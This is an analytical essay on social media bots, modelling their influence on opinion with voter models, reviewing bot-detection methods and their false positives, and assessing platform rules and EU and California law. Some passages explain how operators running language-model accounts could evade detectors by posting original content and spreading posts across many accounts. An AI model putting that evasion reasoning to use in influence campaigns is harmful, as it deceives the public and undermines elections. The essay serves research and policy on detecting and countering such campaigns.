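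This assumes that everyone saw the same number of these posts. If we use the actual concentration of exposure and keep the other posts equal for everyone, the gain falls to 0.7 points, just inside the interval. If 90% of the most exposed 10% of users already supported Trump, it falls to 0.2 points. Even with five times the weight per post, it would be only 0.5 points.

The study therefore provides little evidence about w per message. So few posts from these accounts reached anyone who could still be persuaded that the result would have looked much the same whether the posts had almost no influence or more than a newspaper's. Party loyalty would make the predicted effect even smaller, and so would the eight-month period if it was too short to reach the long run.

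The weight per account, w, has no typical value. In the Russian campaign, 1% of the accounts produced 89% of the campaign's posts in people's feeds, so the average account in that group appeared about 800 times as often as the average account outside it. The few heavy posters may have had a weight far above an ordinary person's, and most of the others had almost none. Multiplying the number of accounts by an average weight would give the right total only by chance.

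The rest of the evidence tends to suggest that a bot's message carries no more weight than a person's. Famous accounts predict people's stances much better than bots do, and no field data suggest that a bot's message outweighs a friend's. But famous accounts and bots differ in audience as well as in persuasiveness, so measuring the weight of a message directly would require people to receive the same message from a bot and from a person.

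### Effects that a comparison of voters would miss

So far the evidence supports the view that people have overstated the influence of bots, but the voter model provides a serious counterargument. If most of a bot's influence reaches people through other people, comparing exposed and unexposed voters understates the effect, because the campaign has moved both groups.

Suppose everyone in a large population can hear everyone else, but only half of them also hear a group of bots, which take up 4% of those listeners' attention. All the bots hold opinion 1, as do 40% of individuals at the start. The table shows the outcome at two speeds of copying over eight months.

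| Rounds in eight months | Rise in the average opinion | Gap between exposed and unexposed individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (2.5 rounds a year) | 2 points | 2 points |
| 20 | 20 points | 1.6 points |

When individuals copy each other frequently, the bots move everybody by about 20 points, but a survey comparing exposed and unexposed individuals finds a gap of less than two. At the slower pace that Fernández-Gracia and colleagues fitted to elections, the gap is as large as the average rise. The comparison still misses half of the effect because unexposed individuals have also moved, but the amount it misses is small.

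The main question is therefore how often people change their political opinions by copying others, and how widely they mix. The election data suggest that this copying is slow, as does the stability of opinions in surveys, although that stability could also mean that campaigns on both sides cancel each other out. Properly measuring the indirect effect would require an experiment that exposes whole communities to bots and compares them with communities left alone.

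Even that design would miss some effects. Eady and colleagues point out that a foreign campaign can also succeed by provoking a domestic reaction to it, for example by weakening people's faith in elections. A survey of policy positions would not measure this, nor would it detect a spiral of silence, in which people keep their opinions but stop expressing them.

### Accounts that can hold a conversation

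The bots in the voting game could only display a vote, and the Russian accounts of 2016 mostly reached people through short posts that others had shared. An account run by a language model can also reply at length in a persona chosen for the reader. We can't estimate the weight of such an account from the older studies, but some of them suggest whether it might be higher or lower than that of the earlier accounts.

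Starnini and colleagues describe a survey experiment on wealth redistribution in which artificial social media interactions narrowed the gap between people's opinions when they were extended discussions, but not when people read short texts. People also moved more toward somebody they felt close to. If the same holds for conversations with a machine, an account that argues patiently and seems similar to its reader would have a higher weight per contact than a bot that repeats a slogan. Munger's result that a bot's effect depends on its profile is consistent with this.

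More persuasive posts still have to reach people who might change their minds. In the calculation for 2016 that assumes equal exposure for everyone, doubling the weight of each Russian post raises the long-run gain from 1.4 to 2.7 points. Persuading more people would depend much more on getting the posts in front of undecided users, whom the 2016 campaign mostly missed. Language models may help with that too, since one operator can run many accounts that each look for a different audience. Both the voter model and the hashtag experiment suggest that spreading messages over more accounts and more readers works better than repeating them to the same few.

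## Bot detection and what the models ask of it

Researchers usually judge a bot detector by how many bots it finds and how many people it mistakes for bots. In the voter model, the long-run average opinion depends on how much influence the accounts that never change their opinion still have on each side after a removal. Finding and removing a few influential bots can therefore shift that average more than removing most of the others.

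### Weight removed and accounts removed

Suppose 20 stubborn people with opinion 0 face 30 bots with opinion 1 in a network of 1,000 individuals. Five of the bots have weight 4 and the other 25 have weight 0.4. The bots' total weight is 30, so the average opinion settles at 60%. The table shows what happens if a platform removes either the weak bots or the strong ones.

| Bots removed | Share of bots removed | Bot weight left | Long-run average | Average ten rounds after the removal |
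|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| The 25 weak bots | 83% | 20 | 50% | 57% |
| The five strong bots | 17% | 10 | 33% | 53% |

Here, a detector that finds 25 of the 30 bots removes only half as much weight as one that finds five, despite its much higher detection rate. Timing also matters, because individuals keep copying the bots' opinion from each other after the bots are gone. Even when the platform removes the strong bots, half of the eventual change takes 24 rounds, so removing them just before a vote undoes little of their influence.

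If nobody opposes the bots, removing most of them only delays consensus. Bots with a total weight of 30 halve the remaining disagreement among 1,000 individuals every 24 rounds. If a platform removes 80% of that weight, each halving takes 116 rounds, about five times as long, but the average share of individuals who agree with the bots still goes to 100%. To change the outcome, the platform would have to remove every bot, or the population would need some stubborn people on the other side.

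Real campaigns can be even more lopsided than this example. In 2016, a few very active accounts posted most of the Russian campaign content that people saw, so finding those few would have mattered far more than finding all the rest.

### Finding bots by whom they retweet

BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, is the best-known bot detector. It scores one account at a time, using a machine-learning program trained on labeled examples and about 1,200 features of the account's profile, posts, contacts and timing. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues use only the record of who retweeted whom, and they label all the accounts in a discussion at once.

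Their starting point is that bots mostly retweet people, not other bots, while people also mostly retweet people. They give each retweet link a penalty that depends on the labels of the two accounts:

- 0.44 if a bot retweets a person
- 0.61 if a person retweets a person
- 0.83 if a bot retweets a bot
- 1 if a person retweets a bot

The method multiplies each penalty by a weight that rises with how often one account retweeted the other. The weight is close to zero unless the retweeter is very active and the other account is popular. The best labeling has the lowest total penalty.

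Trying every labeling is impossible, since even 100 accounts allow more than 10^30 of them. But if the penalties for the two matching pairs add up to no more than those for the two mixed pairs, the task becomes a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly. Each account is a node in a network, with one extra node for "bot" and another for "person", and each link has a weight. The computer separates the two extra nodes by cutting links with the smallest possible total weight, and each account takes the label of the extra node it is still connected to.

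With the values that Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues chose, the matching and mixed penalties both add up to 1.44. The pipes between accounts then have zero capacity, so no account's label depends on any other's. The method therefore reduces to labelling an account a bot if its retweets of others, weighted as above, exceed about 2.3 times the retweets it receives. If all links count equally, an account that receives one retweet is labelled a bot if it retweets three accounts but a person if it retweets two.

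For the evaluation, people labeled about 300 accounts in each of six Twitter discussions. The table gives the accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The only other detector tested was BotOrNot.

| Discussion | Accounts labeled | Labeled as bots | AUC, retweet method | AUC, BotOrNot |
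|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter, 2015 | 262 | 21 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2016 | 285 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Pizzagate conspiracy theory, 2016 | 304 | 23 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| US presidential debate, 2016 | 300 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Leak of Emmanuel Macron's emails, 2017 | 256 | 19 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Hungarian election, 2018 | 300 | 24 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

When both methods wrongly flag about 5% of people as bots, the retweet method finds more than 60% of the bots and BotOrNot finds fewer than 20%. The retweet method also works in any language (*Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model*, 2018).

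These scores probably overstate the method's accuracy. Labelers were told that bots generally retweet more than they write, which is close to what the algorithm measures. A devoted supporter who retweets all day and writes nothing would therefore look like a bot to both. Half of the labeled accounts came from the most active retweeters and half from the most retweeted users, so the sample contained few of the ordinary accounts in between. The test also counted one to two thousand verified users per discussion as people.

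Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues note that bots could escape detection by posting their own content and retweeting each other. Some bots already do this. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) describe a network of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. The accounts followed each other and often amplified each other's posts.

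### Why most flagged accounts can be people

If a detector finds 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people, then among 100,000 accounts, 1% of them bots, it flags 900 of the 1,000 bots and 4,950 of the 99,000 people. Only 15% of the flagged accounts are bots. If 15% of all accounts were bots, the same detector would be right about 76% of the accounts it flags. The reliability of a flag therefore depends on how common bots are, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

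Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured how often Botometer misclassifies accounts. They collected daily scores for three months for 4,134 accounts, including US and German politicians and openly declared bots, and assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. With a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German elections had used, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of all bots. When the people in the sample were German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots. If bots made up 1% of accounts instead of 15%, the share of flagged accounts that were bots would fall from 59% to about 8%.

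The scores also changed over time. Of the openly declared, mostly English-language bots, 27% scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Two studies that use the same tool in different weeks can therefore count different accounts as bots.

Nobody outside the platforms knows what share of accounts are bots, and published estimates differ widely. WashU's *Are bots winning the war to control social media?*, a university article, reports that a detector with up to 98% accuracy classified 25–68% of Twitter users as bots, depending on the time and topic. Twitter put false or spam accounts at 5% of its daily users. If 5% of accounts were bots, a detector that was right about 98% of bots and 98% of people would flag about 7% of accounts. Either the sampled discussions contained many more bots than Twitter as a whole, or the detector was much less accurate on accounts it had not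 been tested on.

### What wrong removals do to the average opinion

Wrongly removing an ordinary individual is unfair to that person but doesn't change the equilibrium share x*, which depends only on the fixed accounts. Wrongly removing a stubborn person changes x* because that person's account is one of the fixed ones.

If 30 bots of weight 1 face 20 stubborn people, x* is 60%. A good detector that removes 27 bots and one stubborn person lowers x* to 14%. A poor one that removes half of each group leaves it at 60%, but the random swings grow from about 7 to 10 percentage points because there is less fixed weight to stabilize opinion. A detector that removes six bots and ten stubborn people raises x* to 71%, leaving the bots' side better off than if the platform had done nothing.

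This last case is possible because committed people can behave much like bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) cites a study of the debate over wearing masks in which Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts. The researchers checked all 500 by hand and found no bots. Many of the flagged users were just very active.

Detection errors may also be more common on one side. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on such labels could inherit the bias. If there are no bots and each side has 20 stubborn people, wrongly removing a quarter of those on one side raises average support for the other side from 50% to 57%.

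### The dispute over bot labels

Gallwitz and Kreil go much further than Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, arguing that studies based on Botometer have not found any malicious bots. An earlier study had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, chosen at regular intervals from the ranked list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only one tweet.

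Gallwitz and Kreil also checked 121 of the nearly 198,000 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. People ran 116 of them with no sign of automation, and many of these people were doctors or health researchers. The other five accounts used some automation, but none used it to spread claims against vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil add that researchers can get almost any share of bots they expect by moving the threshold for counting an account as a bot.

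These checks are convincing evidence that the published counts were far too high, but weaker evidence that there were no social bots. Finding none among 109 accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts being social bots, or some 7,300 of the 270,572 flagged followers. In the vaccine sample, 11 of the 132 accounts had disappeared before anyone could check them, and some may have been bots that Twitter removed. Gallwitz and Kreil also did not check accounts that Botometer had rated as human, where the most convincing bots would be.

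Hays and colleagues examined the datasets used to train and test bot detectors. On one popular dataset, checking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" separated bots from people with 98% accuracy, because the human accounts came from a project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. On another, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, within five points of the best detector.

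They then trained a program on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. In seven of ten cases, its accuracy was between 52% and 62%, with bots and people weighted equally, where guessing would give 50%. It scored higher, at 77–84%, only on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. High scores on these benchmarks therefore mostly reflect how researchers gathered the accounts. A more recent survey, *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), also warns that overlap between training and test data can inflate bot-detection scores.

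Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, some of whom developed Botometer, replied to both critiques. Their main objections are these:

- Gallwitz and Kreil use a narrower definition of a bot than Botometer does. Botometer counts partly automated accounts, such as those that repost headlines or copy posts from another platform automatically.
- Politicians and other public figures, whose accounts often have staff behind them, are not a fair sample of users.
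- Simple rules tuned to one dataset will naturally do well on it, which does not show that general detectors are useless.
- Both critiques tested only detectors that learn from labeled accounts and ignored those that look for groups of accounts acting alike.
- Bots come in networks built by one operator, so any collection of known bots will share quirks. A complete and unbiased dataset is impossible.

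The argument about definitions doesn't justify the vaccine count, because only five of the 121 accounts qualify even if every automated account counts as a bot. Botometer's developers had similarly suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts were partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found one partly automated account. The objection about groups is stronger, since neither critique tests group-based detectors.

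Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and despite the tone of the dispute, both sides recommend checking a sample of flagged accounts by hand. If a researcher puts the number of bots from a Botometer study into the voter model's formulas without such a check, most of the accounts counted may be people.

### Accounts run by language models

Older signs of automation, such as clumsy language and repetitive posts, are less useful when a language model does the writing. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on realistic imitations. They collected posts by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. One language model wrote a short description of each user from their past messages, and two others then replied as that user in real discussions.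 This produced about 264,000 pairs of real and imitated messages.

Their best detector reached an AUC of 0.97 on single messages of this kind. On single messages from real Twitter bots, the best result was 0.72, while existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Averaging the scores of all an account's messages raised the AUC to 0.99 for the same bots. With only 20 messages per account, the AUC was still about 0.97.

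Those results are probably too optimistic for current bots. The real bots in the test had revealed themselves as bots in their own posts, and they date from before language models were as good as they are now. In the imitation data, messages were harder to detect if they were short, if they came from the larger of the two models, or if the model had seen how the user replied in similar discussions. Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

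When bots are rare, even a detector with an AUC of 0.99 can flag more people than bots. If 1% of accounts are bots, and the scores of bots and people follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people finds about 82% of the bots, but fewer than half of the flagged accounts are bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors for automated bans, and that a person should review each case before any penalty.

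Averaging over messages also favors operators who spread their posts across many accounts. One bot that posts 100 times a day has the same total weight as 100 bots that each post once a day, if everyone hears all of them. A detector gets 100 messages from the single bot in a day, but needs 20 days to get 20 messages from any of the others. Operators can keep the same total weight and lower the risk of detection by running more accounts, and language models make this cheap.

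Other researchers look at what accounts do. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines profile details and text with patterns of activity, partly by using the fact that a repetitive sequence of actions compresses into a smaller file than a varied one. Ariyarathne and colleagues write each account's posts, replies and retweets as a string of symbols, cut the string into short segments, and measure how much each segment differs from the earlier ones. People's behavior changes moderately, while bots tend to change either very little or drastically, for instance when an operator gives an old account a new purpose. The ChatGPT-run accounts had human-looking sequences of actions, but the kinds of content they posted varied more than people's did.

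### Looking for coordination

Similarities between accounts may reveal a common operator even when each account posts too little to be judged individually. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains that researchers link accounts by shared behavior because covert groups may not follow or mention each other openly. Most methods use only one kind of behavior, such as sharing the same links.

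The difficulty is that busy accounts look alike by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, address this in four steps:

1. For each pair of accounts, they measure how similar the retweeted posts are, and do the same for hashtags and links. Rare items count for more than popular ones.
2. They draw items at random for accounts that are equally active, and calculate how often chance alone produces at least that much similarity. This gives a p-value for each kind of behavior.
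3. They multiply the p-values for the pair, so that several mildly suspicious signs add up.
4. They multiply the results over all the partners of an account to get the account's final score.

In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similarity that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. Two accounts that each use hashtags 500 times typically have a similarity above 0.9 without coordination.

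Silva and colleagues tested the method on 152,000 accounts, some from nine campaigns that a platform had identified and others belonging to ordinary users who discussed the same topics. The average AUC was about 0.75. It was close to 1 for campaigns in Venezuela and Cuba, but about 0.6 for two from Iran and 0.34 for another, where the method tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts. A platform would not know in advance how well the method would work on a new campaign.

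The method can score only accounts with enough activity, which excludes about half of the campaign accounts. This matters less for a voter model, since accounts that rarely post usually carry little weight in it. But the exclusion also makes the test easier, because campaign accounts were about half of those that remained. They would be far rarer among all the users of a platform, so most of the accounts flagged there could again be people.

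Coordination is also common among people who believe in what they share. Party supporters who retweet the same posts on the same day may be scored as suspicious, and they are the stubborn people whose removal shifts x*.

### What outside researchers cannot see

Most of this research depends on data that platforms control, and that data has become harder to get. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues could collect retweets and follower links through Twitter's public interface and a web crawler. Trokhymovych and colleagues write that platforms now make it difficult to get account information beyond the text of posts. They used Reddit comments from before November 2018 and exported 16 Telegram chats by hand. In 2026, Ariyarathne and colleagues used Twitter data from before the platform was renamed X.

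Platforms have better data, but outsiders cannot check their conclusions. Hays and colleagues note that companies keep their removal systems secret and may have an incentive to misstate how many bots there are. Researchers have been secretive too. Gallwitz and Kreil obtained the list of supposed bots for only one study.

Access to posts and profiles would help to identify bots, but estimating their weight also requires knowing how often people saw each account's posts and what else was in their feeds. The five strong bots in the first example might have the same posting rates and follower counts as the 25 weak ones, but carry more weight because the platform's recommender shows their posts to more people. Unless the law requires platforms to share records of what people saw, outside researchers have to guess an account's weight from its posting rate and follower count.

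## What platform rules and laws change in the model

A rule about bots can shift the long-run average opinion only if it changes how much fixed weight each side has. For bots that take up a small part of people's feeds, that weight is roughly the product of the number of bots, how often each one posts, the share of people who see its posts, and how readily people copy each post. Most rules act on one of these four factors, while counter-bots add weight to the other side.

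### Which number each rule changes

In the earlier example, 30 bots of weight 1 hold opinion 1 and face 20 stubborn people who hold opinion 0. The average opinion settles at 30/(30 + 20), or 0.6. If the platform labels the bots and people then copy them half as often, the bots' total weight falls to 15 and the average settles at 15/(15 + 20), or 0.43. The bots' side loses its majority even though every bot is still posting. The table applies other rules to the same case, with effects chosen only for illustration.

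| Rule | What it changes | Assumed effect | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 60% |
| Label on bots | How readily people copy each post | Halved | 43% |
| Posting limit | Posts per bot | Halved | 43% |
| Removal or identity checks | Number of bots | 10 of 30 remain | 33% |
| Change to the recommender | Share of people who see the bots | Cut to a quarter | 27% |
| Counter-bots | Weight on the other side | 20 bots of weight 1 added | 43% |

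The label and the posting limit have the same effect here because only the product of the factors matters, but an operator can respond to them differently. If each bot may post only half as often, the operator can restore the original weight by adding 30 bots, so a posting limit works only where new accounts are hard to get.

A posting limit that applies to everyone also restricts people who post often. Suppose three bots each post ten times a day, while on the other side two activists each post six times and eight other stubborn people each post once, for totals of 30 and 20. A limit of three posts a day cuts the bots' total to 9 and their opponents' to 14, and average support for the bots' opinion falls from 60% to 39%. If the campaign instead runs 30 bots that each post once a day, the same limit affects only the activists, and the average rises to 68%.

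Recommender rules can also help either side. In a chronological feed that shows every post, three bots that each post ten times a day have a total weight of 30. If the recommender shows at most one post per account per day, their weight falls to 3, and against 20 stubborn people, average support for the bots' opinion drops from 60% to 13%. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one may therefore strengthen the accounts that post most.

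The rules also work at different speeds. Among 1,000 individuals, the label and the 20 counter-bots both lead to 43%, but half of the change takes about 20 rounds with the label and about 11 with the counter-bots, because people copy fixed accounts more often when those accounts have more total weight. If the bots have no stubborn opponents, a label or a partial removal only delays consensus on the bots' opinion.

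### Do AI labels make messages less persuasive?

The figure of 0.43 assumes that a label halves a bot's weight, but the experiments closest to this question suggest that labels have a much smaller effect.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the writer was an expert AI, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change the size of that shift.

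If the same holds for bots, labeling the 30 bots would leave the average near 60%. Even a label that cut their weight by a tenth would lower the average only to 57%. Results on a social network could differ, though, because the experiment's label described the AI as an expert, which may lend a message authority, and participants read only one message. A label on an account that poses as a neighbor or a fellow veteran also reveals that the account lied about who is speaking, which may reduce trust more than the experiment's label did.

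Labels may have more effect on what people share. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran experiments with about 5,000 people in the US and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether or not it was true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

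Less sharing shrinks a bot's audience, which lowers its weight just as distrust does. In the Russian campaign of 2016, people saw most of the posts through retweets. If three-quarters of a bot's audience came from sharing and a label cut sharing by a fifth, the bot would lose 15% of its audience, and the average in the example would fall from 60% to 56%. A fall to 56% is a more plausible guess at a label's effect than a fall to 43%.

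### California's bot disclosure law

California's bot law has applied since July 2019. According to a California Assembly summary, it prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. An operator who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. In the model, the law therefore acts on the weight of each bot post, through disclosure, and not on the number of bots or their posting rates.

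California's "bot law" covers less than its name suggests. It defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, automated, so an account whose operator writes some of the replies may fall outside the definition. The ban doesn't cover a campaign about immigration or vaccines that asks for no vote and sells nothing. A prosecutor also has to prove intent. The law puts no duty on platforms, which are in the best position to notice an undisclosed bot.

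The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the definitions and the ban. The Assembly passed it, but a committee held it back on 29 August 2025, the last action in its published record. A separate state law, the AI Transparency Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026, and its duties for large platforms begin in January 2027. The act covers AI-generated images, video and audio, so it does not apply to a bot that posts only text.

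### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services rather than the people who run bots. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to public debate and elections, and consider how fake or automated use contributes. They must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against those risks. The Act largely leaves the choice of measures to the companies and mentions changes to recommender systems as one option, but it requires them to offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

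The DSA could therefore change any of the model's factors, but it does not set a value for any of them. Smaller platforms have lighter duties, such as handling reports of illegal content and giving users reasons for restrictions, and do not have to assess systemic risks. A few bots pose a greater threat to a small community than to a large one, yet an independent forum with 1,000 members is far below the threshold for the risk duties. Those duties cover a Facebook group of the same size only because Facebook is so large.

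The DSA's rules on data access may matter as much as its rules on risk. Large platforms must let researchers use data that is already public. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks. This data could include the missing records of what people saw.

Enforcement so far has concentrated on transparency. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, proceedings began in December 2023, and one of three breaches concerned the blue checkmark, which marks an account as verified. Any user could buy it without X verifying anything. The other two concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access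 to public data.

A misleading checkmark has the opposite effect of a label because it increases a bot's weight. If buying one doubled that weight, the 30 bots would have a total weight of 60 and the average would rise from 60% to 75%. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator, explains that the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to verify users but does prohibit them from falsely suggesting that they have.

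In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X got six months to carry out the plan, so the deadline falls in January 2027.

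Other cases come closer to bots without settling what platforms owe users who face a campaign of opinion:

- In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, after Romania's presidential election, over the risk that coordinated or automated accounts could exploit its recommender.
- In November 2026 it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender, described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The finding concerns a "rabbit hole" effect on users.
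- On 3 December 2026 it reached another against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticizes Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in large numbers, often automatically. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

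The Commission is also investigating Grok, the chatbot on X, which users had prompted to make sexualized images of real people, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what to expect for more contested harms if regulators fail in a case like this. Bots that argue for a lawful political opinion are a highly contested kind of harm. The Meta case suggests that the Commission will fault a platform for poor detection of automated accounts, but those accounts were used for fraud, which is illegal regardless of its effect on opinion.

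### The AI Act's transparency duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act deals with disclosure directly. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with authority. The article distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one under their own authority. Three of its duties bear on bots:

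- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The guidelines list AI bots on social networks as an example.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognize it.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text lapses if a person has genuinely reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

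The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It gave providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). That date has passed, so all three duties now apply. Fines for breaking them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

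The first and third duties could lower a bot's weight if labels make readers discount what it posts. A machine-readable mark cannot lower that weight by itself, because readers don't see it, but it could help a platform find bots or decide which posts to label. However, Article 50 does not cover platforms that merely distribute other people's content, and the European Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and help users recognize AI content.

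Several kinds of bot in the models also fall outside it. A script that posts the same slogan every hour needs no AI, and the guidelines exclude simple rule-based replies. An AI account that only broadcasts may not have to announce itself, because that duty applies only when people can address the system and it can respond. In the voter model, people copy an account they have only read. The account's posts on politics may still need a label under the third duty, unless the person running it uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A volunteer who runs 30 AI accounts for a cause might qualify for that exception, but a paid consultant would not.

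A deployer outside the EU is still covered if it foresees that its output will reach people in the EU, for instance because it directs posts at them. It is unclear whether a European authority could collect a fine from such a deployer.

### Objections to labels, removals and identity checks

Some critics object that disclosure rules threaten anonymous speech, which US courts have long protected. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Defenders usually reply that a bot label reveals that a program is speaking, not who runs it. This is true of California's law, but the EU guidelines also expect AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for somebody, to disclose whom they act for. A rule like that would remove the anonymity of a dissident who uses an agent to post.

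Platforms are also likely to label or remove people by mistake while most detectors flag many people along with the bots. A wrong label does less damage than a wrong removal, at least in the model. If labels halve an account's weight, and a platform labels 27 of the 30 bots but also five of the 20 stubborn people, the average settles at 49%, compared with 43% for perfect labeling. But mistakes may go uncorrected for longer if nobody can see whose weight a label has halved. The DSA partly addresses this by requiring platforms to give users reasons for restrictions on their posts and a way to complain.

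Operators who want to deceive people can ignore a disclosure rule. If ten of the 30 bots accept a label that halves their weight and 20 don't, the average falls only to 56%, and only the honest operators lose influence. Supporters of disclosure can answer that the rule gives authorities a reason to act against the other 20 without judging what they post. The AI Act also puts the first duty on whoever builds the system, so that disclosure does not depend on each operator's honesty. This helps much more with commercial chatbots than with models whose weights anyone can download and run privately, even though the Act's transparency duties extend to open-source systems.

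Identity checks limit the number of accounts, which makes them harder to ignore, but they also require the most from ordinary users. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which person. An issuer gives each person only one, and websites can limit how many accounts each credential supports. An operator would then have to buy or steal credentials instead of opening accounts freely.

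Such a system could keep a platform from learning users' names, but people would still have to trust the issuer, and those without documents might not get a credential. The average also depends on who declines to take part. If a check shuts out 20 of the 30 bots, the average falls to 33%. If half of the 20 stubborn people also leave, because they fear exposure or cannot prove who they are, it rises to 50%. A check also cannot stop 30 committed people, each with a valid credential, from posting what the bots posted.

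### Helpful bots

A health agency or a charity could also run counter-bots that spread accurate information. In January 2026, Ng and Carley (2026), in *BotSim*, simulated whether such bots could stop malicious ones from spreading a conspiracy theory. The model has 1,000 people in a network of close-knit groups joined by a few shortcuts, and each step runs as follows:

1. Each account produces new messages with a 40% chance, one if it is a person and two if it is a bot.
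2. People read each message they received in the previous step with an 80% chance.
3. Accounts pass messages on to their neighbors, each with an 80% chance. Unconvinced people pass on everything, but believers in the conspiracy pass on only messages that support it.
4. People change sides once they have read enough messages. The threshold is 72, the middle of a range of estimates from human studies.

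Ng and Carley compared two kinds of helpful bots. Correcting bots turn false messages they receive into accurate ones. Messaging bots post accurate information without first receiving a false message. The table gives the average number of steps until believers outnumbered the others and until everyone believed.

| Bots in the simulation | Steps until believers are the majority | Steps until everyone believes |
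|---|---|---|
| Malicious only | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Malicious and correcting | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| Malicious and messaging | 18.5 | 27.1 |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the first averages over cases ranging from one malicious bot for every ten people to one for every person, while the others all have one for every five people. Some of the delay may therefore come from the other rows having fewer malicious bots.

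In BotSim, believers did not become the majority within 100 simulation steps when there were at least 1.6 messaging bots for every malicious bot. With 200 malicious bots, that takes 320 messaging bots, and bots then write about half of all new messages. In the voter model on a complete network, 200 equally weighted opponents would hold the average at 50%. BotSim needs more because believers stop passing on accurate messages, so each convert both strengthens the malicious side and weakens the other.

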